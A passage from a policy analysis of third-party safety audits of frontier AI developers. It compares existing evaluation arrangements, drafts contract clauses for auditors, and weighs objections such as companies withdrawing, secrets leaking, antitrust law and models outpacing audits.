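| Who chooses and pays | The company chooses; no rule on payment | Anthropic chooses; METR takes no payment for evaluations | The government pays; the company can decline | The government pays; the company can decline |
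| Access | Not specified | Similar to an employee's | Negotiated, sometimes including unreleased safeguards | Up to 30 days before release |
| Duty to answer findings | Must fix problems, with no deadline | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Verified follow-up | No outside check specified | Unknown | Sometimes, through repeated tests | Unknown |
| Publication | Reports go to the board; no public report promised | METR publishes, with limited redactions | Partial, and often by the company | Unknown |
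| Consequences | None announced | Public criticism | None known | None in the framework, but the government has used export controls |

METR's agreement is the strongest on access and publication, but a single company can end it. The accord covers six companies but lets each of them decide most of the important terms. No arrangement in the table both takes the choice of evaluator away from the company and stops it from refusing to be evaluated, the combination that worked in Gujarat.

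The row on duties to answer findings has the most unknowns, and it may be the easiest to improve. A company that has already let evaluators into its offices would give up little by promising to reply to them in writing.

### Clauses that would strengthen an agreement

The signatories have until 31 December to hire their auditors, so they could still put better terms into those contracts. The following draft would cover most of the gaps:

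1. An independent body will assign the auditor from a published list and pay it from a fund to which the company contributes. The company may object only to a specific conflict of interest.
2. The auditor will assess whether the company's controls are adequate, as well as whether they work as designed. It may examine any model, record or decision that it considers relevant, and interview staff in private.
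3. Within 30 days of receiving a finding, the company will publish what it will do, by when and which executive is responsible. If it rejects a finding, it will publish its reasons.
4. The auditor will test each correction itself after the deadline, and again a year later. It will choose the date of the second test and give no notice.
5. The auditor has the final decision on its report. The company may remove only information in categories listed in this contract, the auditor will mark every cut, and an independent referee will settle disputes within ten days.
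6. If the company misses a deadline for a serious finding, the auditor will publish the fact, and the company will not release a more capable model until the auditor has confirmed the correction.
7. The company may leave the agreement on six months' public notice. It must still answer every finding the auditor made before the notice expired.

The first clause has the best evidence but is the hardest to arrange by the end of December, because no such body exists for frontier AI. The company and its auditor can agree to the clauses on replies, follow-up and publication by themselves. A company that can't yet accept an assigned auditor could promise to keep its chosen auditor for at least two years, so that it couldn't dismiss them after a bad report.

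Companies would probably resist the sixth clause most, because it could delay a release. They do sometimes accept delays, though. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. The clause would require a company to commit to such a halt in advance, without knowing which model it would affect or how far ahead its competitors would be. This would be reasonable only if the auditor used a narrow definition of "serious", such as a fault that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Otherwise a dispute over a minor recommendation could delay a product that does a lot of good.

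### Companies could walk away

A company that dislikes these terms could refuse to sign or leave later. This is a good objection, especially to a strict agreement. The accord may have attracted six signatures partly because it requires so little, and a stricter one that only Anthropic and OpenAI signed would leave the other four developers with no commitment.

A notice period could give the auditor time to finish and publish its work after a company decides to leave. Without one, the company could end the contract on the day it saw a damaging draft. The company could also deposit money with a third party at the start and lose it if it left early. A $50 million deposit might keep a company from leaving over an embarrassing paragraph, but it probably wouldn't if the audit threatened to delay its main product by six months.

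The rest of the pressure to stay in the accord would have to come from outside. Large customers could buy only from developers with a current audit, much as clothing brands used their orders to enforce safety rules in Bangladesh. The Illinois law will also limit what a company gains by leaving, since the company will still need a yearly audit. If several companies leave anyway, that will be a strong argument for turning the accord into law.

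### Secrets could leak

METR's staff use Anthropic's hardware and offices, so they don't need to take sensitive files away. That reduces the risk of careless leaks but not the risk that an evaluator remembers a valuable idea and later works for a rival. AI companies already accept this risk with their own engineers, who also change jobs, and six evaluators under contract add little to it.

The fifth clause would let a company remove information that is dangerous to publish at any time, such as a working method for bypassing a safeguard against biological weapons. The auditor could still report that the weakness existed, how serious it was and whether the company had fixed it, which is what most readers need to know.

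### Joint standards could break competition law

Competitors who agree on common rules, even safety standards, can break antitrust law if the rules let them restrict output or shut out rivals. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that steel companies were not immune from an antitrust claim after they packed a fire-safety association's annual meeting with supporters to vote down plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The Court also recognised that private safety standards can benefit competition when fair procedures keep them free of such bias.

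A standards body for AI audits could follow that distinction by setting rules for access, auditors' qualifications and reporting, and leaving prices, release dates and the amount of training to each company. People who don't work for the largest developers should hold most of the votes. Desai warns that smaller developers may be unable to afford an expensive assurance process, so requirements should depend on how dangerous a model is.

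The draft clauses mostly avoid the antitrust problem because each company could sign them separately with its auditor. Even the halt in the sixth clause would depend on one company's unfinished correction, not on an agreement among competitors to slow down. The shared fund and the assignment body would need more careful legal advice. The president's signature on the accord doesn't protect companies enough, because informal encouragement from officials doesn't by itself exempt them from antitrust law.

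### Models change faster than audits

Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are developing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A simple example shows the problem. Say that a developer releases a new model every ten weeks, and that an evaluator starts on release day and needs eight weeks. Its report will describe the newest model for only this share of the time:

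(10 − 8) / 10 = 20%

If the evaluator receives the model six weeks before release, it will finish two weeks after the launch, and the share will rise to 80%. Early access therefore matters about as much as the evaluator's speed. The June framework's 30 days of early access would help, but they are for government agencies, and the accord doesn't specify pre-release access for anyone.

Early access won't help if the tests are out of date. An auditor can reduce this problem by spending more time on how the company makes decisions, which changes more slowly than its models do. It can check whether the company tests every version, who sees the results and whether anyone has ever stopped a release because of them. Automated tests can then cover each new model between the longer reviews. For AI agents, Desai describes a similar combination of an established examination of a company's controls and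 technical tests that the assessors repeat every quarter.
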